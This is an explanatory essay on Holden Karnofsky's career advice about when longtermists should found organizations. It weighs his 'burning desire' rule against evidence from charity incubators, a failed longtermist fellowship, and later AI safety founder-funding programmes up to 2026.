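# The entrepreneur aptitude in Holden Karnofsky's career framework for longtermists

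## The aptitudes framework and what Karnofsky means by an entrepreneur

Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends a few to donors, and Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. On 4 June 2021, while running Open Philanthropy, he published "My current impressions on career choice for longtermists" on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Eleven days later, Karnofsky (2021), in *Open Philanthropy's new co-ceo*, announced that Alexander Berger would share the chief executive's job. Karnofsky kept the grantmaking on pandemics, on risks from advanced AI, and on efforts to get more people working to safeguard the long-run future, so he was advising people on how to enter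 a field that he also funded.

### Aptitudes, paths and causes

Many longtermists already got their career advice from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit whose largest funder was Open Philanthropy. It often recommended paths, which are career plans aimed at a particular role, usually on a particular problem. Karnofsky starts from aptitudes, his word for clusters of skills that a person can build in many jobs, including jobs with no link to effective altruism, and later apply to many problems. For example, 80,000 Hours wrote in its notes to a podcast episode about the essay that a person might try to become great at digesting hard problems instead of trying to become a researcher at a top AI lab.

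Karnofsky lists nine aptitudes: organization building, running and boosting; political and bureaucratic work; conceptual and empirical research on core longtermist topics; communication; entrepreneurship; community building; software engineering; information security; and academia.

His main argument for thinking this way is that people can test an aptitude early in a career. Suppose someone wants to work on AI safety and gets no offers. A plan built around that cause gives them little idea what to do next, and the rejections may reveal little about their ability, because the field has few openings and hiring depends a good deal on chance. Someone who wonders whether they would make a good manager, however, can look for a management job at almost any kind of organization. Within a year or so, they can begin to tell from promotions, reviews and the opinions of colleagues, who need not be longtermists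 to judge this well. By contrast, doing well in the first year of a twenty-year plan is weak evidence about how year fifteen will go.

Karnofsky expanded on this in *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass* (2021), an interview that Wiblin and Harris released on 26 August. He asked listeners to imagine two project managers. One hopes to build the skills for a project-management job at an effective altruist organization. The other only plans to get good at project management and find out whether it suits them. Twenty years later, the effective altruist organizations do not need project managers, but there is an opening that nobody foresaw, perhaps at an AI lab outside the movement, where a valued employee gets a voice in important decisions. The second manager had spent those years on the more useful question of whether to keep going or switch to another aptitude. The example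 slightly understates the first manager's prospects, because both people did the same work and presumably learned much the same things, so the first could apply for the unexpected job too. The first manager does, however, risk staying too long in work that fits badly because the plan calls for it.

Robert Wiblin, who conducted the interview, found the line between aptitudes and paths blurry, and Karnofsky agreed. In the essay, he had already conceded that the two are nearly the same for academia and information security. An aspiring economics professor, for example, needs a doctorate in economics under either framework.

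The evidence for all this is thin, as Karnofsky admitted. When asked why progress on an aptitude should be easier to observe, he said he was not really sure why he thought so. His broader views come from looking at people who are doing great things and asking how they got there. Early in his own career, for example, he joined a company that made predictions about macroeconomic events simply because he wanted to be able to do that, and what he learned there later helped him start an organization that answers hard, poorly defined questions. But this method tends to miss people who built an impressive skill and never found a longtermist use for it. By contrast, Wiblin and many of his acquaintances had taken jobs for their impact very early and done well. They had also expected to be good at those jobs, however, so it is impossible to tell from their success whether impact or expected ability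 was the better guide.

### Choosing among the nine

Karnofsky gives two rules of thumb for picking an aptitude. The first is to minimize N, the number of people who are more in demand for that aptitude than the person choosing. Less formally, people should do what they will succeed at. The second is to take intuitions and feelings seriously, though he does not think people's instincts about their careers are usually correct. He thinks most good careers involve a lot of experimenting and changing course, and that people learn faster when they follow their curiosity. Enjoyment also matters because, in his view, it generally takes years of steady work to become good enough at something to be professionally in demand.

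Both rules rest on the empirical claim that "variance within aptitudes probably mostly swamps variance between them." An outstanding person in any of the nine aptitudes probably has enormous expected impact, and a successful one has a lot. Someone barely holding on to a job has less, even if the job looks important on paper. In the interview, Karnofsky said that for most pairs of aptitudes on the list, he would expect more impact from someone good at one than from someone merely okay at the other. He did not deny that some aptitudes offer more impact than others at the same level of success, but he thought any ranking would be a wild guess, sensitive to his current views about causes and to the state of the world.

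The claim covers only aptitudes that Karnofsky had already judged relevant, and the N rule would give odd results without that restriction. Very few people are in demand as harpsichord restorers, so N is small for anyone who becomes one. Karnofsky set this limit himself in the interview. He said he would recommend basketball to someone choosing between winning the NBA's most valuable player award and barely finishing a doctorate in AI, but would send the same person to AI research in almost all other cases. Wiblin worried that people who are not exceptional at anything might commit to whatever they do best and end up neither working on an important problem nor getting the rewards of being at the top of a field. Karnofsky replied that the advice still works reasonably well for such people, because being good is better than being okay.

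A commenter on the essay challenged its emphasis on long preparation, arguing that some of the most striking recent successes had come from people who dropped everything for a short, very intense effort, such as early cryptocurrency traders and amateur forecasters during the COVID-19 pandemic. Karnofsky agreed that people can succeed with much less time invested when an area is new and neglected, and he counted AI safety research in 2021 as such an area. He still expected many opportunities at a critical moment to depend on skills and positions built up over years, such as knowing how to run a large project or organization.

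People whose aptitude never leads to a job working directly on longtermist goals can still help. They can donate, host events, spread ideas among people who respect them and, most importantly, stay ready to change jobs if their skill turns out to matter. Karnofsky thought that someone who excels at something and is truly prepared to switch may often have more expected impact than someone struggling in a supposedly top-priority job.

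The framework's most important feature for a would-be founder is that Karnofsky does not rank founding above the other eight aptitudes. By his reasoning, a talented recruiter who starts a weak organization has probably made a poor choice. Some readers have found the approach too cautious for people who could succeed at something riskier.

### The entrepreneur aptitude

Karnofsky describes the entrepreneur aptitude as founding, building and, at least for some time, running an organization that works on a longtermist goal. He specifically means someone who explicitly sets out to invest in hiring, management and shaping the organization's culture and vision, so that it can keep functioning well if the founder leaves.

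This leaves out a kind of founder common in research, who starts an organization mainly to gain independence for their own work. Such a person might register a nonprofit, win a grant, hire two assistants and publish excellent papers for ten years, and the organization might close as soon as they left. This is a different use of a person's time, and most of the skill involved belongs under research, though Karnofsky does not say it is a bad thing to do.

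The definition also separates the entrepreneur's work from the title of founder. Sometimes one person starts an organization and a later chief executive does much of the hiring and building. On Karnofsky's account, that chief executive has done entrepreneurial work, perhaps more than the founder did. A count of founders may therefore differ a good deal from the number of people who can build an organization that lasts.

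Karnofsky names four people as fairly clear examples of entrepreneurs: Ben Todd, for 80,000 Hours; Jason Matheny, for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research center at Georgetown University; and Elie Hassenfeld and himself, for GiveWell. The list is short partly because many other longtermist organizations had a fair amount of early leadership turnover, which makes it unclear who did most to build them, and because some are academic centers rather than conventional organizations.

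GiveWell is an awkward example for a definition that mentions longtermist goals, because it is known for recommending global health charities. Its inclusion makes more sense given that Karnofsky emphasizes experience gained outside effective altruism, including at for-profit companies. He notes that this emphasis is the main difference between his treatment and 80,000 Hours' similar discussion of nonprofit entrepreneurs. A person can learn to build an organization at an ordinary technology startup and later use the skill on a longtermist project. After a commenter pointed out that much of effective altruism's funding exists only because some people became very wealthy and gave their money away, Karnofsky added a note to the essay acknowledging that a founder might also have an impact through philanthropy.

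The aptitude closest to entrepreneurship on Karnofsky's list is "organization building, running, and boosting", which means bringing generally useful skills to an existing organization. These skills include project management, recruiting, fundraising, finance, law, events and office management. His examples include Beth Jones, then director of operations at Open Philanthropy, and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. People can learn these skills at nearly any employer that needs them, and Karnofsky especially likes small, growing organizations, where a newcomer can try several kinds of work.

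Chief executives could fit under either the organization-building or the entrepreneur aptitude, because Karnofsky counts executive leadership as part of organization building. An executive who joins an existing organization inherits a purpose, a staff and some idea of what good performance looks like, and helps the organization meet goals that it mostly already has. An entrepreneur has to supply these things. Karnofsky thinks that early in an organization-building career, performing well matters more than enthusiasm for the employer's mission, but he would generally have people found an organization only when they badly want that particular one to exist.

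Entrepreneurship also differs in the feedback it provides, and so fits the framework less well than most of the other aptitudes. The framework's main attraction was that people could find out fairly easily how they were doing. Employees can judge by raises, promotions and the enthusiasm of close colleagues, but a founder has no boss to promote them, and Karnofsky regards an organization's progress after the first couple of years as largely a judgment call.

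80,000 Hours' *Organisation building*, a guide to the same cluster of skills, lists entrepreneurship but treats founding an organization as a separate and harder step. Helping to found an organization can be even more valuable than strengthening an existing one, according to the guide, and for a few people it could be a fantastic early move. But people who work on their own projects get less feedback and mentorship, and spreading their effort over so many tasks makes it harder to develop specialist expertise.

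### Karnofsky's warning about advice

Karnofsky closes the essay by discouraging readers from "taking advice", by which he means making a radically different decision because of what they believe a particular person would want them to do. Career choice is personal, and an adviser can easily miss something important about someone's character or situation. He is nervous about advising people he knows well, and more so about advising strangers on the internet. He hopes readers will weigh his points on their merits and use several frameworks, including 80,000 Hours'.

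The essay nonetheless became a standard recommendation. Lizka (2022), in *Intro to career choice*, placed it first in a reading sequence on the Effective Altruism Forum. In a comment on the essay, described as "very quick reactions", an 80,000 Hours staff member agreed with the vast majority of what Karnofsky had written about which talents are worth developing, and guessed that he put somewhat more weight on personal fit. The staff member also conceded that 80,000 Hours' broad career categories were too high-level, and that its priority paths often overshadowed them. Less than three years later, 80,000 Hours launched a set of guides to useful skills, and *Our new series on building skills* (2024) credited discussions with Karnofsky and his essay as part of the inspiration.

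## Karnofsky's view: found when there is an organization you strongly want to exist

In the 2021 essay, Karnofsky writes that founders have more duties than anyone can really learn to do "the right way", and usually get very little training or guidance. They have to be able and willing to do many things "just well enough" and put their energy into the few that are worth doing "reasonably well".

Suppose someone starts a nonprofit that audits the safety practices of AI companies. In the first few months, she has to register the organization, set up payroll, find an office, talk to funders, hire two people and work out what an audit should involve. A lawyer, an accountant and a recruiter could each find fault with her work in their field. If she is clear that the organization exists to produce audits outsiders can trust, she will put most of her effort into the audit method and the two hires,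 and accept an ugly website. A founder with a vaguer purpose has little basis for setting priorities and may work on the website for months.

Karnofsky concludes that the best person to found an organization is someone so convinced that it ought to exist, and can succeed, that they can hardly imagine working on anything else. He thinks such people tend to have a very clear idea of what they are trying to do, so they know how to make tradeoffs. They are also willing to work hard for a long time without much reliable guidance.

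Karnofsky's practical rule is that "it's probably not time to be an entrepreneur" for someone who has no organization they feel "a burning desire to create (or at least, a strong vision for)". The rule depends on how a particular person feels about a particular idea. He sets no quota for founders and does not say that few people should become one. Someone who has no such desire this year may have one in three years. He treats the lack of that desire as a reason to wait, but does not claim that having it makes the idea good or the person able.

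The words in parentheses make the condition easier to meet than his portrait of the ideal founder, since a strong vision is enough without a burning desire. Desire helps explain why a founder would keep going through a bad year, while vision helps explain how they would know which tasks to neglect. A person might badly want "something for AI safety" to exist without being able to say what it would do. Karnofsky does not discuss that case, but by his reasoning the person should probably wait, because they would have the stamina but not know what to prioritize.

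### The example of GiveWell

Karnofsky cites no research on founders to support this advice, which closely matches his own experience. In 2004 he was working at Bridgewater, a hedge fund, and wanted to give to charity, but he found nothing that compared charities by how much good they did. As he recounts in South Park Commons' *Holden Karnofsky fireside chat*, he and Elie Hassenfeld started an eight-member club around 2006 that met weekly to make its own estimates. The two then went full-time, with money from their former coworkers and their boss. In the interview that Wiblin and Harris released, Karnofsky said he had been "on fire" to start GiveWell and could not believe that it did not already exist. He expected to be much more productive there than anywhere else, which made the decision easy.

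He gave a fuller account of the idea's origin in 80,000 Hours' *Interview with Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of GiveWell*, from around 2013. While at the hedge fund, he had spent much of his free time thinking up businesses and nonprofits that might do a lot of good. He thought the best idea was the one he "bumped into" because he was a customer nobody was serving. Having a need yourself is one way to learn that it is real, which is hard to judge from the outside. On this account, his strong desire for GiveWell was also some evidence that other donors would want it. An AI safety researcher who keeps running into the same obstacle might have similar evidence for a new organization, but someone who has never worked in the field probably would not.

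In the same interview, however, he called his confidence "kind of irrational" and said that entrepreneurs are very commonly "a little bit insane", convinced of their ideas without the data to support them. In at least one rough check, he had estimated that one percent of the charitable giving market would be about $2 billion a year, so GiveWell could matter without becoming mainstream. But he did not know whether enough people would use it, and he thought it would have fallen apart if he had been less passionate about it.

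Karnofsky's experience as one successful founder is fairly good evidence that conviction keeps founders going, but it does little to show that convinced founders are right. Many people whose organizations failed were presumably just as sure. Finding out whether conviction predicts success would require comparing convinced founders with lukewarm ones, including those who failed.

GiveWell's early years also complicate the claim that conviction brings a clear idea of what to do. At first, Karnofsky and Hassenfeld asked charities to apply for grants and published the information they received. They then found that the best opportunities overseas were much cheaper and better supported by evidence than those in the United States, and for years they worked only on global health and poverty. Karnofsky was sure that donors needed better information, but he still had to learn which charities to study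 and how.

He made a related point in 2021, while comparing longtermism to a young organization. People starting something often do not quite know what they are doing, or even what the mission is, and he thought this was the wrong time to raise a lot of money or hire a lot of people. He had struggled with when to hire at both GiveWell and Open Philanthropy. A founder who hires too early has employees who want to help but does not have a good sense of how they can. So "strong vision" should probably not be taken to mean a finished plan.

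### Testing and building the aptitude

Karnofsky suggests that someone with no organization in mind take a job that teaches them about parts of the world that interest them and about how organizations work. They may later notice a "gap in the market" that they are excited to fill. The small, growing organizations he favours for organization building also suit this purpose, especially for someone willing to take whatever role is available. The fifth employee may see budgeting, hiring and fundraising up close while someone else is responsible for keeping the organization running.

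Karnofsky took his first hedge fund job for the pay and convenience, and his second largely for what he could learn. He later thought that with better career advice he might have become an entrepreneur earlier, because he had the personality and skills for it but hadn't realized it. Other people may overlook their own aptitude in the same way, and waiting for an exciting idea would not necessarily reveal it to them.

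If someone has an idea that they think could succeed and would be extremely excited to pursue, Karnofsky thinks trying it could be a great way to learn. This holds even for a conventional technology startup, which might also make its founder money to give away.

Karnofsky thinks a founder is doing reasonably well in the first couple of years if the organization's finances are in reasonable shape, it has had no clear disasters, and it has done pretty well at attracting talent. After that, assessing progress becomes largely a judgment call.

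These early signs are mostly about survival, and an organization could show all of them without doing any good. But such a low bar has some merit. Karnofsky recalled that GiveWell took about four years to reach $1 million a year in donations to the charities it recommended. In 2012 the figure was over $9.5 million, and it later grew to hundreds of millions. Someone who judged GiveWell only by its second-year donations might have told its founders to give up.

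Sound finances are also weaker evidence for a nonprofit than for an ordinary company. A startup's customers usually pay because they want the product, but a longtermist nonprofit can be in excellent financial shape because one large funder liked its proposal. Success in hiring may be better evidence, since talented people usually have other offers and can examine the organization closely before joining.

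Karnofsky also warns that it can take several years, and sometimes more than ten, before a founder can responsibly leave a successful organization. At GiveWell, he needed about a decade. After meeting the philanthropists Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz in 2012, he and Hassenfeld began working with them through a project called GiveWell Labs. That project became Open Philanthropy, which split off in 2017, and Karnofsky left GiveWell to lead it. By 2018 he was discussing with Tuna, Moskovitz and Alexander Berger how Open Philanthropy could run without him, but he did not finish handing it over until 2023.

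Founding a startup takes longer if it succeeds, because the founder may have to stay for a decade rather than moving on after a failure at eighteen months. This is a serious drawback for anyone who expects very powerful AI soon.

Open Philanthropy also had a much easier start than GiveWell. It grew inside an existing organization, with colleagues who already worked together and two donors who had billions of dollars to give away. GiveWell is therefore the only organization Karnofsky helped start from nothing.

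### Low-guidance jobs

Karnofsky returned to the subject in February 2023, in an article about jobs that could reduce the risks from AI. Most of the article covers fairly recognizable work, such as safety research, information security and government. A separate section covers what he called low-guidance jobs, which involve projects that did not exist yet, or barely did, so anyone who took one on was unlikely to get much mentorship.

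His main example was developing safety standards for AI, which would involve working out what evidence would show that a system had become dangerous and what a company should then have to do. He also wanted someone to help outside safety researchers work with AI companies' most advanced models. A third party could vet the researchers, help them with security and negotiate agreements over intellectual property. Another project would train potential board members of AI companies, because he knew of few people who were both prominent enough for such boards and well informed about the largest risks. Several of these projects would probably need a new organization, though not all low-guidance work does.

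He thought that making one of these projects work could have a huge impact. But he expected most people to find a fit more easily among the other jobs, so he listed those first. He also warned that a project might make less sense in reality than on paper. According to his summary table, the low-guidance options make sense almost exclusively for people who read about them and instantly think "That's me".

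This is close to the conviction condition, except that Karnofsky was now supplying the ideas. A reader who got excited about training board members would have learned of the gap from him instead of discovering it firsthand, as he did with GiveWell. He evidently thought that people could feel strongly enough about someone else's idea to found an organization around it, and incubators depend on the same possibility.

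He did not want the size of the risk to push people into jobs that suited them badly. He thought they should build skills outside AI, if necessary, while they waited for a great fit. He also considered a "time to be a hero" attitude to the problem unhelpful and possibly harmful.

### Karnofsky's own choices since 2023

That same month, Karnofsky announced he would take leave from Open Philanthropy, starting on 8 March, to explore working directly on AI safety. He thought transformative AI might arrive within the decade, though he put the chance at no more than 50 percent. He planned to start with safety standards. He had said in his talk at South Park Commons that he would love to fund an organization that set such standards, but that none existed yet. By the time of his leave, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, was working on them with others, and he wanted to see whether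 he could help.

He wrote that if he went full-time, he would join or start another organization. He had always hoped to help build several organizations, which he thought suited his talents and interests better than running one indefinitely. He said his goal at both GiveWell and Open Philanthropy had been, from the first day, to build something that could be great without him and then move on to build something else.

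His earlier interview with 80,000 Hours does not fit this account very well. He then expected to stay at GiveWell indefinitely, possibly for the rest of his life, though he would leave if he found something with more social impact. He may always have wanted GiveWell to be able to run without him, and only later decided to leave. His career was probably less planned than the 2023 announcement makes it sound.

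By mid-2023, Karnofsky had plenty of experience as a founder, and some AI labs were interested in the standards he wanted to work on, but he did not start an organization. In July, he announced in *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky, 2023) that he would stay on as Director of AI Strategy and work exclusively on AI. He said in a footnote that he had not reached the point of wanting to join or start another organization, and that Open Philanthropy was the best place for him to do this work for the time being. His own rule would recommend this choice to someone who did not strongly want to start an organization.

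In *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century* (January 2024), Karnofsky recommended openings at the UK AI Safety Institute, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, along with fellowships that lead into US policy work. He chose mostly large employers because he expected them to offer a smoother experience than starting an organization or joining one that was very new, small or unsettled in its goals. He made an exception for METR, a smaller nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, because he advised it regularly and knew it well. He was writing for people who did not already know much about AI risk, and he did not say that these jobs would do more good than founding, so his recommendations do not necessarily mean he had become less enthusiastic about small, growing organizations. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest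 in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

Later in 2024 he left Open Philanthropy's staff, but stayed on its board, and became a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. He was doing little grantmaking by then and wanted to end any confusion about his influence over grants, especially given his marriage. He moved to Anthropic around the start of 2025. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded that July, he described his job as advising Anthropic on preparing for the risks of advanced AI. Much of the work concerns its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the protections Anthropic should have in place as its models become more dangerous. Harvard's *Holden Karnofsky*, an affiliate profile, still listed him at Anthropic in May 2026, and Carnegie Endowment's *Holden Karnofsky* lists him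 as a former scholar.

Karnofsky founded two organizations but has worked for other people's since 2023. This is not strong evidence against founding in AI safety. ARC and others had already begun the project that interested him most. Also, nobody would see him as neutral wherever he worked, because he is married to Anthropic's president, and he explained in the 2025 interview that much of a nonprofit's value is its neutrality. Most potential founders do not have this problem, which would have been a particular handicap for an organization that set standards for AI companies.

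He also said in 2025 that AI safety had changed. For years, people in the field had mostly worked on theory, raised awareness or built the community. They had to be self-driven and put up with not knowing whether their work was succeeding. Now, he said, someone could have a boss, a defined task and a clear way to tell whether it had worked. He thought this was a much healthier environment for probably most people. Wiblin quotes him as saying that people no longer have to be "a conceptual self-starter" to help.

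Karnofsky was talking about AI safety work in general, but the change makes taking a job more attractive compared with founding an organization. In 2021 he told people without an idea for an organization to take a job largely for what it would teach them. By 2025 many of them could take a job in AI safety and be useful fairly quickly. Those jobs exist partly because other people founded organizations such as Anthropic and METR.

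## The case that AI safety needs more founders and can train them

Two comments under Karnofsky's essay anticipated much of the case against waiting for conviction. One commenter thought Karnofsky was probably right that people should found an organization only when they strongly want that particular organization to exist. But Charity Entrepreneurship, a London nonprofit that recruits people and helps them start charities, seemed to the commenter to be doing better than this rule would predict. The commenter wondered whether the rule stops applying when a well-run programme combines good ideas, vetting and training with a strong pool of applicants, but admitted to not having looked into it closely.

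Another reader wrote that the essay had probably been bad for their life plans. It made them think they could carry on much as before while focusing slightly on building an aptitude, when they should have asked what needed to happen in the world and pursued it directly. They would advise exceptional people to try things that are likely to fail but could have very large benefits, such as startups. They accepted that Karnofsky's safer approach suited a broad audience, because a community full of people whose risky projects had failed might not be much use in a crisis. This is one person's experience, and they also suspected that they were now doing too little to build their own skills. The first comment is easier to check, because Charity Entrepreneurship has been running for years.

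### How a charity incubator works

Charity Entrepreneurship, also called Ambitious Impact (AIM) since February 2024, looks for ideas before it looks for founders. Its researchers start with a long list and narrow it in stages. In the year to March 2025, one round on global health began with around 240 ideas and ended with four recommendations, including cognitive behavioural therapy to reduce crime. A round on farmed animals cut about 130 ideas to three (Charity Entrepreneurship, 2025).

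Other staff recruit the founders, going through thousands of applications to find 10 to 20 participants for each programme. AIM's co-founder Joey Savoie said in *AMA with Ambitious Impact's Co-founder & CEO Joey Savoie* (2025) that he had once put too much weight on experience in a particular field and too little on traits such as hard work.

The participants then take a two-month course, mostly online. They work together on small projects in subjects such as cost-effectiveness, management and fundraising, so they can find out whom they work well with before choosing a co-founder and an idea. *After launch. How are CE charities progressing?*, a 2023 update, listed seed grants of $50,000 to $200,000 per project, stipends, office space in London and a network of about 100 founders, funders and mentors. A charity that has not yet registered can operate through a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity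 that handles money for it.

AIM ran two such rounds in the year to March 2025 and launched nine charities. One of them, ACTRA, took up the therapy idea and works in Latin America. Ambitious Impact's *Announcing four new charities!* (2025) reported that a later round produced four more, with $696,000 in total seed funding. That averages about $174,000 per charity.

Karnofsky valued conviction because it gives founders a clear idea of what they are doing and keeps them working without much guidance. An incubator's research can provide much of that clarity, and training and a co-founder make the lack of guidance less of a problem. The incubator probably cannot teach stamina, so it has to select people who have it. Some participants may also become very attached to an idea during the two months, and so satisfy Karnofsky's rule by the time they launch. A successful incubator is therefore mainly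 evidence against his advice that people without an idea take a job and wait for one.

### How the incubated charities have done

The 2023 update covered 23 organizations launched over four years. Charity Entrepreneurship estimated that 40 percent of them (about nine) matched or exceeded the cost-effectiveness of the strongest charities in their fields, such as those recommended by GiveWell or Animal Charity Evaluators. Another 40 percent (about nine) were in a "steady state", meaning they had some impact but had not reached that level, or their cost-effectiveness was less clear. The remaining 20 percent (about five) had shut down or might do so.

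These categories are loose. Every charity counted as steady in its first year, whatever it had done, and the last group included both charities that had closed and charities that were expected to close. In the discussion of *After launch. How are CE charities progressing?*, one reader called the success rates implausibly good. Another would have expected a rate closer to 5 percent and asked whether the measurement was circular, since an incubator that picks ideas it rates highly will tend to rate the resulting charities highly too.

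Savoie agreed that circularity was a real concern and thought outside evaluators were the best remedy. He defended the high success rate by arguing that few charities compete to do the most good per dollar, so there are easy wins left. He also pointed out that a charity can succeed at a much smaller scale than a startup. One spending $1 million a year at twice the effectiveness of GiveWell's best would count as a success, though a startup investor would consider that size negligible. He guessed that perhaps one in 25 of the charities had a real chance of becoming very large.

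There is some outside evidence. The Lead Exposure Elimination Project, which Charity Entrepreneurship incubated in 2020, secured its first policy change, in Malawi, after eight months. Giving What We Can's *AIM*, a page written for donors, puts the incubator's total at over 50 charities and $68 million raised as of 2025, and notes that evaluators have backed some of the charities. But Giving What We Can knew of no direct evaluation of the incubator. AIM has cautioned that reviews of its charities vary in method and depth, and that some mention a charity only briefly while assessing a whole area of work.

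The record is strong evidence that people can found good charities without a prior burning desire to do so, but weaker evidence that the training works. AIM accepts a tiny share of its applicants, and people that capable might have done well anyway. Comparing them with applicants who narrowly missed a place would help separate the effect of the programme from the effect of selection.

The model may also suit some kinds of organization better than others. AIM tried a version for companies, whose founders pledged half their exit money to effective charities. It drew over 3,000 applications, and AIM chose 38 founders and launched 24 startups across two cohorts. Baas and T.K. (June 2026) announced in *AIM’s Founding to Give Program* that AIM would not run another round for now, though they hoped someone else would run an amended version. The charity programme continues, but its next round, which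 starts in February 2027, is for animal charities only, according to the EA Forum's *Ambitious Impact* page.

AIM has mostly worked on global health and animal welfare, where researchers can often find trials of an intervention before anyone founds a charity to deliver it. An AI safety incubator would rarely have such evidence.

### The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Fellowship

Jade Leung, Ben Clifford and Rebecca Kagan tried to incubate longtermist organizations between April 2020 and May 2021, with funding from Open Philanthropy. The commenter who cited Charity Entrepreneurship was also hopeful about this project, but it had just closed.

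They began by surveying possible founders. More than 250 people replied, but fewer than 25 had a strong track record in both longtermism and entrepreneurship. In autumn 2020 they ran a ten-week, part-time fellowship that cost roughly $80,000. The ten participants joined without being committed to an idea and spent about 16 hours a week on the fellowship. Seven groups emerged, of which five applied for seed funding and three received offers, ranging from $16,000 to $53,000. Only one person took the money and continued with the project, which was research into physical measures to improve productivity and protect life, such as better air quality and earthquake preparation.

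In spring 2021 the organizers tried starting with ideas. They chose 15 from existing lists, found a respected adviser for each, and went looking for founders. People were fairly willing to take on someone else's idea, and 24 percent of the 50 they approached applied to be the founder. But only one idea reached the stage where its adviser assessed candidates. The others needed more development or more support than the project could promise, or their advisers lost enthusiasm. The organizers concluded that the field had almost no fully worked-out ideas with broad support.

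The project closed mainly for lack of staff. One founder left for another job, one went to graduate school, and the third did not want to run it alone. One of them also doubted its value. They attributed most of this to personal circumstances. The closure still counts slightly against the view that conviction can be replaced, since a founder who could hardly imagine doing anything else would probably have stayed.

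The organizers nonetheless thought someone should try again, preferably with a narrower programme run by people who knew one field well. An1lam, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought the organizers had learned less about longtermist entrepreneurship than they believed, because the project had not put much emphasis on entrepreneurship and had ended up resembling typical effective altruist activities. This is difficult to rule out from one fellowship with ten part-time participants.

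### Kidd's argument for more founders

The fullest statement of the opposing view is *AI safety undervalues founders*, a November 2025 post by Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, which trains AI safety researchers under established mentors. Kidd argues that the field gives too much status to researchers and prolific writers, and too little to people who start organizations or do field-building, which means bringing people, money and institutions into a field. Kidd described the post as "a lot of hot takes" with less support than he would like, disclosed an obvious conflict of interest as a founder and field-builder, and listed ChatGPT as a co-author.

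The main argument is that a good researcher adds one researcher's work, while someone who founds a training programme or a research organization can add dozens. Kidd wants the field to become 10 to 100 times larger within eight years and thinks that founders and training programmes are the main constraint. As evidence, the version on the Effective Altruism Forum gives yearly growth at MATS of 2.2 times in applications from mentors and 1.8 times in applications from fellows, but only 1.25 times in the number of researchers deployed. The first version, on LessWrong, gave the same figure for deployed researchers, but put mentor growth at 1.5 times and said that applications from trainees were growing faster than that.

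If the field grew 1.25 times a year, it would be about six times larger after eight years. Kidd's lower target of ten times would take growth of about 1.33 times a year, not far above the current trend. The higher target of a hundred times would take nearly 1.8, so the field would have to grow about as fast as fellows' applications. A shortage of organizations to hire people could explain the gap between applications and deployment, but so could many of the new applicants being unsuitable, or MATS having become better known. Interest is growing faster than the field, but these figures don't establish whether more founders would close the gap.

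Kidd also thinks that the field selects against founders. People who worry about AI catastrophe tend to be sceptical, averse to risk and drawn to theory, traits that don't help with winning over investors or shipping an early product. Those who could either found organisations or do research have reasons to choose research, which often brings more status and pay and better access to offices and advisers. Even admired founders in the field, such as Beth Barnes of METR and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, mostly hold research-heavy roles.

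Kidd also says that AI safety grantmakers have sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of young organizations, which may have been right in particular cases but discouraged people from building anything ambitious. An influential 2022 memo argued against mass movement-building because it would lower the field's quality. Meanwhile, frontier AI companies kept growing by a factor of two to three each year.

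Kidd answers the objection that great founders will succeed without help by noting that Y Combinator, the best-known startup incubator, has produced some great companies. Kidd also says that a workshop in the winter of 2021–22 provided connections that helped MATS grow and that would probably have been hard to make otherwise. In response to the objection that the field lacks good ideas, Kidd lists several research areas that could absorb more people and suggests prizes and incubators to find others. Other readers disputed much of this, including whether growth of this kind helps at all.

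The proposed remedies mostly involve status and money. Kidd wants podcasts to interview more founders, career advisers to treat founding an AI safety organization as a leading path, office hubs to hold events for aspiring founders, and large funders to invite proposals for new organizations and give examples of what they want to see.

### What had changed by late 2026

Large funders now do what Kidd asked. Luke Muehlhauser leads AI governance and policy grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. In December 2025 he wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that perhaps most of the activities that would help had no significant project carrying them out, mainly because nobody sent in promising applications. His team had several times designed an organization itself, headhunted a founder and persuaded that person to take the money, and he wanted to do far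 more of this.

In September 2026 the funder launched Project Tailwind, an open call for founders with a list of dozens of organizations it would like someone to start. It also planned to use talent scouts, pay a bounty for successful referrals and hold pitch days, according to Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out three sizes of grant:

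| Stage | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | Develop an idea and build a team over 9 to 18 months |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | Launch and grow an organization over 18 to 36 months |
| Scale | $20 million to over $200 million | Back a world-class founding team or expand a proven organization |

The largest grant accepted in the 2020 fellowship would fall well below the bottom of this table. Funders then preferred short grants with frequent checks. By 2026, Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion in a year to technical AI safety, security and field-building, up from $168 million in 2024, according to its update *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It gave $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman,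 it approved $10 million for him to set up an institute. The same update suggests that many people, especially staff at frontier AI companies, could do more good by starting their own projects.

Pre-seed grants make conviction somewhat less necessary, since they pay people to find out whether an idea is worth pursuing. But Coefficient Giving still expects the best founders to "have strong opinions on the best approach", which is close to Karnofsky's idea of a strong vision. It tells people who cannot commit considerable time over several years to consider joining a team. It also advises everyone to speak first to people already working on the problem, who might be better placed to take it on.

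This money could shrink. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80 percent of their value within two years, because many of the field's donors seem to have much of their wealth tied to AI. One person who commented on a draft thought the chance of such a drop was not that low.

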